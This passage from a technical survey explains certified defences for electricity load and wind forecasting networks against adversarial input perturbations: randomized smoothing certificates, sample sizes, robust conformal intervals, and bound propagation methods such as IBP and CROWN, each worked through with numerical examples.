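The gradient helps more when the standard deviation of the noisy forecasts exceeds the tolerance. With a standard deviation of 6% and the same 3% tolerance, the variance formula gives R = 0.047. If the smoothed forecast is flat at x (G = 0), the gradient version gives R = 0.080.

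### RS-Reg and α-smoothing

The RS-Reg method starts from an accepted range of outputs, such as 3% either side of a central value. It measures the share p_A of noisy forecasts that fall inside, and the operator chooses a share P that must stay inside under attack. The inequality for shares gives the radius for one noisy forecast directly:

$$R=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(P)\big)$$

Rekavandi and colleagues found that averaging the noisy forecasts helped little. A single extreme output can drag the mean out of the accepted range, so their proof has to assume that every rejected forecast lands at the edge of the possible outputs. In a test on locating a camera from a photograph, averaging lowered the error but gave smaller certified radii than the unsmoothed model. Their certificate for a limited number of noisy copies also requires a wider accepted range for the smoothed model, and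 in the camera test the tolerance grew from 5 m to 15 m.

The follow-up *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the n noisy forecasts, drops a share α from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. If no more than αn forecasts fall outside the accepted range, trimming removes all of them, even when they all lie on the same side. Suppose each of 50 noisy forecasts has a 90% chance of being acceptable. The plain mean is then guaranteed to be acceptable only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), but trimming 20% from each end raises that to 99%. On the camera task, α-smoothing gave almost the same certified errors as RS-Reg without widening the range.

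The table shows these methods applied to the load example above, with the noisy forecasts assumed to be normally distributed and centred on the base forecast.

| Method | What stays within 3% of the centre | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with outputs clipped to 50–150% of the forecast | the mean | 0.008 |
| RS-Reg, base model | one noisy forecast, 80% of the time | 0.085 |
| Variance | the mean | 0.127 |
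| α-smoothing, α = 0.49, 10,000 copies | the trimmed mean, 80% of the time | 0.165 |
| Percentiles | the median | 0.200 |

The median does better than α-smoothing here because its proof treats forecasts that are too high separately from those that are too low. About 2.3% of the noisy forecasts fall on each side, and the α-smoothing proof allows for an attack that puts all 4.6% on the same side. The ranking of the methods depends on the shape of the distribution and on the tolerance. In the storm example with a tolerance of 10% of capacity, the bounded mean's radius is about twice the median's.

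### The centre of the guarantee

α-smoothing places the accepted range around the base model's forecast f(x), and the definition behind both methods places it around the true value. Zhang and Frank object that the operator publishes neither of these but the smoothed forecast. Moving the range onto the smoothed forecast breaks the proof, because the centre then depends on random noise.

An operator can still use a guarantee centred on the base forecast by allowing for the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose the base forecast is 9,000 MW, the smoothed forecast is 9,150 MW and the tolerance is 300 MW. The guarantee keeps the smoothed forecast between 8,700 and 9,300 MW, so it can rise by at most 150 MW or fall by at most 450 MW. The percentile and variance certificates don't need this correction, because they limit how far the smoothed forecast can move from its original value.

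Zhang and Frank compared their method with α-smoothing on 100 images for each of two tasks. Each method used the noise level that gave it the largest average radius:

| Task | Tolerance | Variance, gradient and output limits | α-smoothing | Images that α-smoothing could not certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of a rotated digit | 10° | 0.210 | 0.120 | 6 |
| Age of a person in a photo | 6 years | 2.152 | 0.817 | 59 |

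Without the gradient, the average radius of their method fell to 0.090 for the digits and 1.651 for the ages. Much of the difference from α-smoothing comes from large noise. At σ = 0.5 or above, α-smoothing certified no digits because too few outputs fell inside the accepted range. The variance and gradient formulas can still certify a radius when most noisy outputs lie outside the tolerance.

The results have some weaknesses as a guide for grid operators. None of the tests used energy data, and the main comparisons leave out the percentile certificate for the median. Both methods ran at a "success probability" of 90%, but this means statistical confidence for one and the share of acceptable outputs for the other. The confidence limits on the variance and gradient are approximations that become exact only with very many samples. In a separate check at 95% confidence, PGD attacks exceeded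 the tolerance inside the certified radius for 2 of 100 digits, which is consistent with that confidence level.

For most of the other digits, the certificates were conservative. The radius at which PGD first broke the tolerance was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) narrows a similar gap for classifiers by adding a limit on how steeply the base model can change.

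### How many noisy copies

An operator can't compute the exact percentiles of the noisy forecasts and has to estimate them from a sample. Chiang and colleagues sort the sampled outputs and pick one slightly further out than the percentile they need, so that it lies beyond the true percentile with high probability. The binomial distribution gives the exact position. The table applies this to the median example above, where s = 150 MW and D/σ = 0.5, with a 0.1% chance of error on the upper side:

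| Noisy copies | Position used, counting from the lowest | Typical limit on the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84th | 144 MW |
| 2,000 | 1,447th | 89 MW |
| 10,000 | 7,058th | 81 MW |
| Unlimited | 69.1st percentile | 75 MW |

Certifying a forecast against larger attacks requires more noisy copies of the input. At D/σ = 2, the upper limit is the 97.7th percentile, and with fewer than about 300 copies, even the highest forecast may fall below that percentile too often to serve as the limit.

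The published forecast is also an estimate. With 2,000 copies, the sample median typically differs from the exact median by about 4 MW, and the guarantee covers only the exact median. The operator should draw the noise after the input arrives, because an attacker who knew the noise in advance could tailor the attack to it.

The confidence level should be chosen as carefully as the number of copies. The α-smoothing camera tests estimated p_A from 100 copies at 75% confidence. For a daily forecast, that level would allow up to 91 invalid certificates a year, whereas 99.9% confidence would allow about one every three years. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence. Certifying a window of several hours requires a stricter level for each hour.

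Estimating the mean of a bounded output requires other tools. Delattre and colleagues list Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the output's range, and the empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the measured variance. For a wind forecast with 10,000 noisy copies of the input, a standard deviation of 3% of capacity and a 0.1% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.9% of capacity to the limit, while the Bernstein bound adds 0.3%.

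Most of the computation goes into running the base model on every copy. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, reports that researchers usually use 100,000 copies per input for classifiers. If a small load forecaster takes a millisecond per forecast, 2,000 copies take two seconds and 100,000 take 100 seconds without parallel processing. A large pretrained forecaster that takes one second per forecast would need 33 minutes for 2,000 copies, which is too long for a wind forecast that is updated every 15 minutes unless many copies run at once.

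Voráček proposes to stop sampling as soon as there is enough evidence to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least 69.1% of the noisy forecasts lie below 9,300 MW. If they do, no attack of length σ/2 can push the median above 9,300 MW. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so checking it repeatedly raises the chance of a false result. Voráček therefore uses a confidence sequence, which stays valid after every new sample.

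### Training with noise and choosing σ

Smoothing works well only if the base model forecasts well from noisy inputs. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a network for such inputs, so Rekavandi and colleagues recommend adding the same kind of noise to the training inputs and keeping the true targets.

For a linear forecaster, noise adds σ²‖w‖₂² to the average squared error, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights. Training therefore shrinks the same quantity that determines the worst Euclidean attack. The earlier example with one temperature input, where demand rises by 40 MW per degree, shows the price:

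| Training noise (°C) | Fitted slope (MW/°C) | Clean RMSE (MW) | Attack that moves the forecast by 40 MW (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 38.5 | 100 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 29.4 | 113 | 1.36 |
| 6 | 16.4 | 155 | 2.44 |

Smoothing with 1 °C of noise changes almost nothing. With 6 °C of noise, the model withstands an attack more than twice as large, but its error on clean inputs is 55% higher.

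In a nonlinear model, the noise can also shift the smoothed mean. The one-unit forecaster described earlier returns 1,000 MW plus 40 MW for every degree above 18 °C. At 17.5 °C its smoothed mean is 1,008 MW with 1 °C of noise and 1,039 MW with 3 °C, because some noisy copies of the input land above 18 °C and none produce a forecast below 1,000 MW. The smoothed median stays at 1,000 MW in both cases.

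More noise makes the smoothed model less accurate, but for a given spread of noisy forecasts the certified radius grows in proportion to the noise level σ. In *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that, on an image classifier, low noise gave higher certified accuracy but smaller radii. They used a second network to choose the noise level for each input, and protected that network with median smoothing because an attacker could also target it. For a load forecaster, it is simpler to try several noise levels on held-out weeks and keep the largest whose clean error the operator can accept. Fixing σ before issuing forecasts also avoids the statistical error of choosing whichever σ gives the best certificate each day.

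A utility that can't retrain its forecaster can put a denoiser, a small network trained to remove the noise, in front of it. The denoiser counts as part of the base model, so the certificate still holds. Chiang and colleagues tested a denoiser on an object detector without retraining the detector. The detector's accuracy score was 48.7% without smoothing, 32.0% with smoothing and a denoiser, and 9.5% with smoothing alone. In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024) also trained their denoiser to keep the smoothed output close to the original model's, which suits a utility that already trusts its forecaster. Load histories should be easier to denoise than many images, because neighbouring hours and the same hour on other days carry similar information.

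### Why long inputs weaken the certificate

Equal changes of ε to d inputs have a Euclidean length of ε√d, as in the earlier example of 24 hourly temperatures, so a radius R protects against changes of only R/√d per input. With R = 0.127, as in the load example, and the same spread of noisy forecasts in every row, the limits are:

| Inputs the attacker can change | Largest equal change per input |
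|---|---|
| 8 wind-speed forecasts for one wind farm | 0.045 |
| 24 hourly temperatures | 0.026 |
| 168 hourly load readings | 0.0098 |
| 512 hourly load readings | 0.0056 |
| 42,500 wind speeds on weather maps | 0.0006 |

A shift shared by many inputs stands out from independent noise. A model can average 168 noisy readings to estimate their common level with a typical error of 0.1/√168 ≈ 0.008, so a common shift of 0.01 is slightly larger than that error, even though it is only a tenth of σ. The certificate has to cover a worst-case model that reacts strongly to that shift.

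Zhang and Frank cite proofs that for a model to stay accurate on high-dimensional inputs, its certified radii must shrink in proportion to σ/√d, so their method improves only the constant factor. They also cite work suggesting that smoothing may not be able to give useful per-entry guarantees for natural images.

Heinrich and colleagues attacked two wind models with very different input sizes, changing each standardised wind speed by up to 0.15. For the single-farm model, which takes eight wind speeds, the attack's Euclidean length D is at most 0.42. Smoothing with noise of σ = 0.42, or about 1.4 m/s, would keep the median forecast under attack between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy forecasts for the original input. For the national model, which takes 42,500 wind speeds, D can reach 31. Keeping D/σ at 1 would then take noise of 31 standard deviations of wind speed, which would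 destroy the information in the weather map.

An operator can reduce d by using a shorter history or by taking some inputs from sources that an attacker can't reach. A certificate is also more useful against an attacker with brief access, who can change only a few readings. A radius of 0.127 covers a change of 127 MW to any one hour of the load history, or 63 MW to each of any four hours.

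## Guarantees for whole windows and probabilistic forecasts by smoothing

An operator who schedules power stations for a whole day needs limits that hold for all 24 hours at once. A certificate for one number, such as tomorrow's load at 18:00, covers only one of those hours.

### Certifying all 24 hours

A network that predicts the whole window returns 24 numbers each time it runs, so one batch of noisy copies is enough for all 24 hours. For each hour, the operator sorts the noisy forecasts and reads off a median and its limits. Each limit covers every attack of length D, so with exact percentiles all 24 would hold at the same time with no adjustment. The percentiles are estimated from samples, however, and if each limit has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the 24 is wrong can reach 2.4%.

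To keep the total at 0.001, the operator allows each hour a failure probability of 0.001/24, or about 0.00004. Statisticians call this a union bound or Bonferroni correction, and it holds however closely the hours' errors are linked. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, split the failure probability in the same way across a set of calibration inputs. The table shows the cost in the earlier example, where the noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of 150 MW and D/σ = 0.5:

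| Noisy copies | Limit on the rise, one hour at 0.1% | Limit on the rise, all 24 hours at 0.1% in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 MW | 163 MW |
| 2,000 | 89 MW | 93 MW |
| 10,000 | 81 MW | 83 MW |

Joint confidence requires relatively few extra copies because the chance of a sampling error drops very quickly as the error gets larger. Cutting the failure probability by a factor of 24 raises the safety margin only from 3.1 to 3.9 standard errors. At D/σ = 2, the minimum number of copies rises from about 300 to about 440. Limits on how far the forecast can fall also need a share of the failure probability, which makes 48 limits at about 0.00002 each.

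### One certificate for daily energy or a ramp

The operator can instead add up the 24 hours of each noisy forecast and certify the total as a single number, so the whole 0.001 applies to it. As in the earlier linear example, the limit on the total can also be tighter than the sum of the hourly limits.

How much tighter the direct certificate is depends on the correlation between the hours, meaning how far the input noise moves them in the same direction. With exact percentiles and normally distributed forecasts, the limits in the same example are:

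| Correlation between hours | Daily energy | Ramp between two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 367 MWh | 106 MW |
| 0.5 | 1,299 MWh | 75 MW |
| 0.9 | 1,712 MWh | 34 MW |
| Hourly limits added up | 1,800 MWh | 150 MW |

Noise in the latest load readings tends to raise or lower the whole forecast, so correlations across the forecast window are probably high. If so, direct certification helps a lot for ramps but little for energy.

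An energy limit can't replace the hourly limits, because an attack could move 500 MW of forecast load from the afternoon to the night without changing the total. An operator who needs both can certify the 24 hourly values, the total and a few important ramps from the same noisy copies, and split the failure probability across all of them. Hourly medians generally don't add up to the median of the total, so the published daily figure may differ slightly from the sum of the hourly ones. Mean certificates are better suited to cases where the two must agree, because the hourly means add up to the mean of the total.

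### Robustness of a probabilistic forecast

A probabilistic forecaster gives a distribution for each hour instead of one number. Operators use its upper quantiles to decide how much spare capacity to hold. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, proposed a definition of robustness for such models. A forecaster is ε–η robust at an input if every change smaller than η moves each hour's distribution by less than ε in Wasserstein distance:

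$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1\big|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\big|\,du$$

F⁻¹(u) and G⁻¹(u) are the u-quantiles of the forecast before and after the change, so the distance is the average change in the quantiles. If every quantile rises by 100 MW, the distance is 100 MW. It is also 100 MW if the top tenth of the quantiles rise by 1,000 MW and the rest do not change, which would matter far more to an operator setting reserves. The definition also treats each hour separately. A forecast in which demand is either high all day or low all day can have the same hourly distributions as one in which each hour is high or low independently, but the first forecast's daily total is much more uncertain.

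To smooth a probabilistic forecaster, Yoon and colleagues add fresh noise to the load history before drawing each sample path, which is one possible future for the whole window. The collected paths form the smoothed forecast. Their theorem limits how fast its distribution can change:

$$\limsup_{\|\delta\|\to 0}\frac{W_1(G_x,\,G_{x+\delta})}{\|\delta\|}\;\le\;\frac1\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G_x(r))\big)\,dr$$

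G_x(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most r, and φ is the standard normal density. For a normally distributed forecast with standard deviation s, the right-hand side is s/σ. With s = 150 MW and σ = 0.1, an attack of length 0.01 moves the quantiles by at most about 15 MW on average. The theorem bounds only the slope at the original input, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on the effect of an attack of any particular size.

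A corollary covers every size of attack and every hour of the window, but its constant is very large. The formula in the proof is

$$C=\frac1\sigma\left(\int_0^\infty\psi(r)\,dr\right)\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

where ψ(r) caps the probability that the forecast exceeds r in size and Z is standard normal noise with one entry per past reading. The average length of Z is about √T for T readings, so the constant grows with the length of the history. If load never exceeds 10,000 MW, the model reads 96 hours and σ = 0.1, an attack of length 0.05 gives a limit of about 49,000 MW, which is vacuous.

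The inequality for shares behind the median certificate gives a much tighter limit, which doesn't depend on the length of the history. The attacked u-quantile must lie between the clean quantiles at Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − D/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + D/σ). At D/σ = 0.5, the attacked 90% quantile lies between the clean 78th and 96th percentiles. For a normal forecast with s = 150 MW, no quantile moves by more than 75 MW, compared with 49,000 MW above for the same attack.

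Even this limit can be needlessly wide, because s includes the model's own uncertainty as well as its reaction to noise. A forecaster that ignores its inputs and always returns the same distribution gets a limit of s × D/σ, although no attack can change its forecast. An operator can avoid this by treating each quantile as a point forecast. For example, the base model returns its 90% quantile for each noisy input, and the median of those values gets a certificate that depends only on how much they vary.

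### Smoothing over future values

Autoregressive forecasters predict one hour at a time and use each prediction as input for the next. Every hour the operator also adds a new meter reading and updates the forecast, so one false reading can disturb all the hours that follow. Yoon and colleagues therefore also use a form of smoothing that adds noise to the future values the model feeds back, but not to the history, and averages the results.

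The change in the later hours is provably at most a constant times the gap between the new reading and the model's own earlier forecast of it. This constant grows with each hour. If it is C for the next hour, it is C(1 + C) for the hour after, then C(1 + C)², and so on. With C = 0.5, the limit for the 23rd hour is about 3,700 times the gap, so the guarantee is useful for only a few hours ahead unless C is very small. Smoothing also dampens the forecast's response to surprising readings that are true, for example after a large factory shuts down, when the forecast should change.

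### DeepAR under attack

Yoon and colleagues tested both methods on DeepAR, a widely used recurrent autoregressive forecaster. One dataset, Electricity, holds customers' hourly consumption, and the model predicted 24 hours from the previous 96. The attacker changed past readings to distort one chosen hour. The experiment measured the radius as the Euclidean length of the relative changes, so 0.4 allows a change of about 4% in every reading or 40% in one. The table gives the error in the first forecast hour as a share of actual consumption, with noise of σ = 0.1 in both smoothing and training:

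| Radius | Ordinary | Smoothed | Trained on noisy data | Trained on noisy data and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.165 | 0.161 |
| 1.0 | 0.555 | 0.558 | 0.402 | 0.403 |

Training on noisy data nearly halved the error at radius 0.4, while smoothing alone had almost no effect. The noise was too small for attacks of this size, since a radius of 0.4 is four times σ. On road-traffic data, smoothing with σ = 0.5 cut the first-hour error at radius 1.0 from 0.561 to 0.489 but raised the clean error from 0.146 to 0.196.

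Smoothing over future values was also less effective against false readings than noisy training. The test appended one false reading and measured how far the later forecasts moved. When the reading was ten times too high, this smoothing cut the movement on Electricity from 0.435 to 0.379, and noisy training cut it to 0.291. When it was 50% too high, smoothing raised the movement from 0.047 to 0.058, and noisy training lowered it to 0.025. These figures measure empirical robustness, since the experiments did not compute the size of any certificate.

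### Attacks through related series

Liu and colleagues tested their related-series attack on DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR that predicts several series together, using data from ten electricity customers. The attacker targeted the forecast for one customer's 24th hour and could alter the series of up to κ of the other nine, changing each reading by up to half the largest value in the history.

The deterministic attack runs PGD on all ten series, including the target. It then ranks the other nine by total change, keeps the changes to the top κ and undoes all others, including any to the target. The probabilistic attack trains a small model that gives each series a probability of being altered and a normal distribution for the changes. The average number of altered series is at most κ, though a single draw can exceed it.

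Their certificate for a smoothed forecaster covers d series at once:

$$\sup_r\big|G(r)-G_\delta(r)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|$$

G(r) is the probability that every series is at or below its threshold in r, and G_δ is the same probability after the attack. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the certificate guarantees nothing once ‖δ‖ reaches σ/√d. The experiments use ten series and σ = 0.1, so this limit is 0.1/√10 ≈ 0.032. Since the noise is relative, that is equivalent to changing a single reading by about 3%. An attacker who shifts one series by the permitted maximum for all 96 hours produces a ‖δ‖ of at least 4.9, more than 150 times the limit.

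The appendix proof handles d inconsistently. The noise has 960 entries, one for each series at each past hour, but the last step uses an average for noise with only d entries. Counting all 960 would replace √10 with √960 and make the certificate vacuous beyond 0.003.

Neither factor is necessary, however. Both come from replacing the size of δ·e, where e is the noise, with the length of δ times the length of e. The product δ·e is a single normal variable with standard deviation ‖δ‖ when e is standard normal, so its average size is about 0.8‖δ‖ whatever the number of inputs. The theorem is therefore true but very loose. The inequality for shares gives a tighter result, with no d in it:

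$$\big|G(r)-G_\delta(r)\big|\;\le\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

The limit is 13 percentage points instead of 100 at ‖δ‖ = 0.032, and 38 at ‖δ‖ = 0.1. It is also useless against an attack with ‖δ‖ = 4.9, because σ is far too small for attacks of that size.

### Training against a learned attacker

Liu and colleagues also turned their probabilistic attack into a form of adversarial training, which they call a mini-max defence. The attacker is a model that learns alongside the forecaster, and training alternates between two steps:

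1. Hold the forecaster fixed and adjust the attacker to increase the forecaster's squared error.
2. Hold the attacker fixed and adjust the forecaster to make the true future values more likely, given the altered inputs.

The attacker keeps what it has learned from one batch to the next, so training doesn't need a new PGD search for every window. But a single learned rule may miss the worst input for a particular window. The defender doesn't know which customer or how many series a real attacker would choose, so the team trained against an average of up to five altered series and allowed changes to any of the ten.

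The table shows results on the Electricity dataset under the deterministic attack. Weighted quantile loss measures how far nine quantiles of the forecast, from 10% to 90%, lie from the true value, relative to actual consumption, so lower is better. The smoothed model was also trained on noisy data.

| Series attacked | Undefended | Trained on noisy data | Smoothed | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
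| 0 | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |

Smoothing helped on unaltered data and when one series was altered, but with nine altered series it did no better than the undefended model. Learned-attacker training lowered the loss by 9% in that case, which is weak evidence because the undefended result had a standard deviation of 0.40. Against the probabilistic attack, it lowered the loss with nine altered series by more, from 1.032 to 0.647, but that attack has the same form as the one used in training.

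Other measures are less favourable to learned-attacker training. With nine series under deterministic attack, it raised the mean percentage error from 101% to 125%, so the central forecast got worse even though the quantiles improved. On traffic data with the Informer transformer, it raised the mean squared error under the same attack from 1.31 to 2.18, while smoothing lowered it to 0.81. On Electricity, smoothing with stronger noise (σ = 0.3) matched learned-attacker training, bringing the loss with nine altered series to 0.734, but it raised the loss on untouched data to 0.305, above the undefended model's.

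### Why noise can improve clean accuracy

Noise improved accuracy on clean data in both studies. In Liu and colleagues' study, training on noisy data lowered the error from 0.285 to 0.229, and averaging over noisy copies lowered it further to 0.218. In Yoon and colleagues' study, noisy training lowered DeepAR's error over all 24 hours from 0.075 to 0.067, although the ordinary model's error varied by about 0.010 between training runs.

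Input noise penalizes large weights, which also reduces overfitting. The earlier temperature example showed only the harm from this penalty because the model already had the true slope of 40 MW per degree. Suppose instead that the slope is estimated from a short history and the estimates are typically off by 20. Shrinking every estimate by a fifth adds a systematic error of 8 but reduces the random error to 16, so the mean squared error falls from 400 to 8² + 16² = 320.

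Yoon and colleagues also note that DeepAR learns from overlapping windows, so noise on every reading alters the target values too, and recent theory links noisy targets to solutions that generalise better. Noisy training may also prepare an autoregressive model for its own imperfect predictions, which it must use as inputs when it forecasts several hours ahead. The benefit disappears when the noise is too strong. At σ = 0.3, noisy training raised DeepVAR's loss on untouched data to 0.300.

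### Prediction intervals that keep their coverage

All the certificates above limit how far a forecast moves, whereas a prediction interval gives a range for the true value, such as a load between 8,400 and 9,600 MW with 90% probability. Conformal prediction builds such intervals from any model. The engineer takes days that the model did not train on, measures how far the true values fell outside the model's lower and upper quantiles, and widens future intervals by the margin that would have covered the true values on about 90% of those days.

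The method assumes that the calibration days and the new day are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) explains that an attack breaks this assumption because the calibration data is clean and the new input is not. Coverage can then fall far below 90%.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) restores the guarantee for regression by using a verifier, software that computes limits on a network's output over a whole perturbation set. Suppose the model's quantiles are 8,500 and 9,500 MW and calibration adds a margin of 100 MW. If the verifier finds that, without an attack, the lower quantile could have been as low as 8,300 MW and the upper one as high as 9,650 MW, the robust interval runs from 8,200 to 9,750 MW. A variant runs the verifier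 only on the calibration days and computes a larger margin once. This makes each forecast faster, but changing the perturbation radius requires calibrating again.

The experiments used small simulated games, not energy data. The model predicted the total reward over five steps, which resembles forecasting energy over five hours. In one game, at the largest radius, an attack cut the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals to 74.5%. The two robust versions had coverage of 98.5% and 96.6%, but their intervals were 74% and 64% longer. At a quarter of that radius, the version with robust calibration kept 91% coverage with intervals only 11% longer. The approach works only when the verifier gives tight limits, and Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for large networks.

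### Robust intervals for a whole window

Smoothing removes the need for a verifier. Earlier smoothing methods for conformal prediction used around 10,000 noisy copies per input, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this to about 150. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one. They state that their method applies unchanged to regression, and it accepts any measure of error, so a load forecaster could use the largest hourly error of the day:

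1. Add noise once to the inputs of each calibration day, run the forecaster and record the largest error among the 24 hours.
2. Sort these errors and choose a margin at a stricter level than 90%.
3. When tomorrow's input arrives, add fresh noise once, run the forecaster and publish a band of that margin around every hour.

Because the error covers the whole day, the band contains all 24 true values at once with the stated probability, and the operator doesn't need to split it between hours. The stricter level is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ) for attacks up to length r. The inequality for shares then ensures that an attack can't reduce coverage below 90%. The level also determines how many calibration days the operator needs:

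| r/σ | Calibration level | Fewest calibration days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 2 | 99.95% | about 1,940 |

With the fewest possible calibration days, the worst one determines the margin, so in practice an operator would want several times as many. The band also varies randomly with the single draw of noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the size of their prediction sets varied considerably more with one noisy copy than with 150. The guarantee holds on average over days and noise draws, so coverage could be well below 90% on heatwave days if it is higher on the rest.

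The method has been tested on image classification and segmentation, but nobody in this line of work has yet reported results for a 24-hour energy forecast. The main obstacle is that the method needs exchangeable data, and load has seasons and trends. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) describes methods that apply a Bonferroni correction across the forecast hours, but their guarantee requires many exchangeable series. Adaptive conformal inference drops that requirement by widening the intervals after misses and narrowing them after successes, so that coverage approaches the target in the long run. This should hold even under attack, since the guarantee assumes nothing about where the data comes from. But the intervals widen only after a miss, and a 90% target allows about 36 missed days a year. An attacker could cause those misses on the days when reserves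 are scarcest.

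## Bound propagation and exact verification of feedforward and convolutional forecasters

Randomized smoothing certifies the mean or median of a network's forecasts over noisy inputs, and its protection per input shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Bound propagation and exact verification prove limits on the original network's forecasts, without added noise or sampling error. They also suit cases where an attacker can change every reading by up to a fixed amount. However, they require the network's weights, and the proof gets harder as the network grows.

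A forecaster with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how the methods work:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-0.5),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1),\qquad f=h_1-h_2$$

The inputs are two recent load readings, in units of 1,000 MW. Both true readings are 0.5, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so each lies in [0.4, 0.6] and their sum s lies in [0.8, 1.2]. When s is below 1, h₂ is off and the forecast is s − 0.5. When s is above 1, the increases in the two hidden units cancel and the forecast stays at 0.5. The forecast's true range is [0.3, 0.5], so an attacker can lower the 500 MW forecast by up to 200 MW but can't raise it.

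### Interval propagation

Interval propagation, often shortened to IBP, carries a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints m and half-widths r, the layer's weighted sums z = Wx + b satisfy

$$Wm+b-|W|\,r\;\le\;z\;\le\;Wm+b+|W|\,r$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both limits gives the limits on the unit's output, which then feed the next layer. This is the exact rule for a linear forecaster, applied to one layer at a time. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary forecasts.

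In the example, the rule bounds h₁ within [0.3, 0.7]. The weighted sum inside h₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so h₂ lies in [0, 0.2]. The forecast's lower bound is then 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and its upper bound is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. The interval [0.1, 0.7] is valid but three times as wide as the true range.

The extra width comes from combinations of h₁ and h₂ that no input can produce. A forecast of 0.7 needs h₁ = 0.7 and h₂ = 0, but the first requires s = 1.2 and the second requires s ≤ 1. Interval propagation stores only the two ranges, not the fact that both units depend on the same sum. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* calls this the dependency problem and attributes most of the overestimation to it. The overestimation can become unmanageable as the number of layers increases.

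The width also depends on how the network represents its function. For every input in the example, the same forecast comes from a network with a single unit:

$$f=0.5-\max(0,\;1-x_1-x_2)$$

Here the unit lies in [0, 0.2], and interval propagation gives exactly [0.3, 0.5]. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Vechev, Mirman and Baader proved that for any continuous function, some network approximates it arbitrarily closely and has interval bounds arbitrarily close to the true range. But *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* proves that interval analysis can't be precise everywhere for a non-invertible function. The response of load to temperature is non-invertible because the same load can occur on a cold day and a hot day. If a network uses one unit for heating below 18 °C and one for cooling above it, with 40 MW per degree each, interval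 bounds for temperatures between 17 °C and 19 °C allow load to rise 80 MW above its level at 18 °C, while the true maximum rise is 40 MW.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a widely used verification method, keeps the inputs in its formulas instead of replacing them with ranges. It encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. If the weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

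A unit that is always on or always off is linear and needs no enclosure. CROWN works backwards from the forecast and replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight. The result is a linear function of the inputs that lies below or above the forecast, and the rule for linear forecasters gives the exact worst case of that function. Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, show that this last step also works for a Euclidean radius.

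In the example, h₁ is always on and equals s − 0.5. For h₂, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so the upper line is 0.5(s − 1) + 0.1 and the lower line is α(s − 1). Because the forecast subtracts h₂, its lower limit uses the upper line:

$$f\;\ge\;(s-0.5)-\big(0.5(s-1)+0.1\big)=0.5s-0.1\;\ge\;0.3$$

Its upper limit uses the lower line:

$$f\;\le\;(s-0.5)-\alpha(s-1)\;\le\;0.7-0.2\,\alpha$$

With α = 0 the upper limit is 0.7, no better than interval propagation. With α = 1 the terms in s cancel and the limit is 0.5, which is exact. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, but a poor choice makes it looser. CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule, while its extension α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient steps to tighten the limit.

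Linear relaxation recovers the exact range here, but it won't always. With many uncertain units, the gaps between the upper and lower lines add up, and no choice of slopes removes them all.

### Mixed-integer programming

An exact method has to consider both states of each uncertain unit. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, and Xu and Teng describe each ReLU unit with a yes-or-no variable b and four linear constraints:

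$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,b,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-b),\qquad b\in\{0,1\}$$

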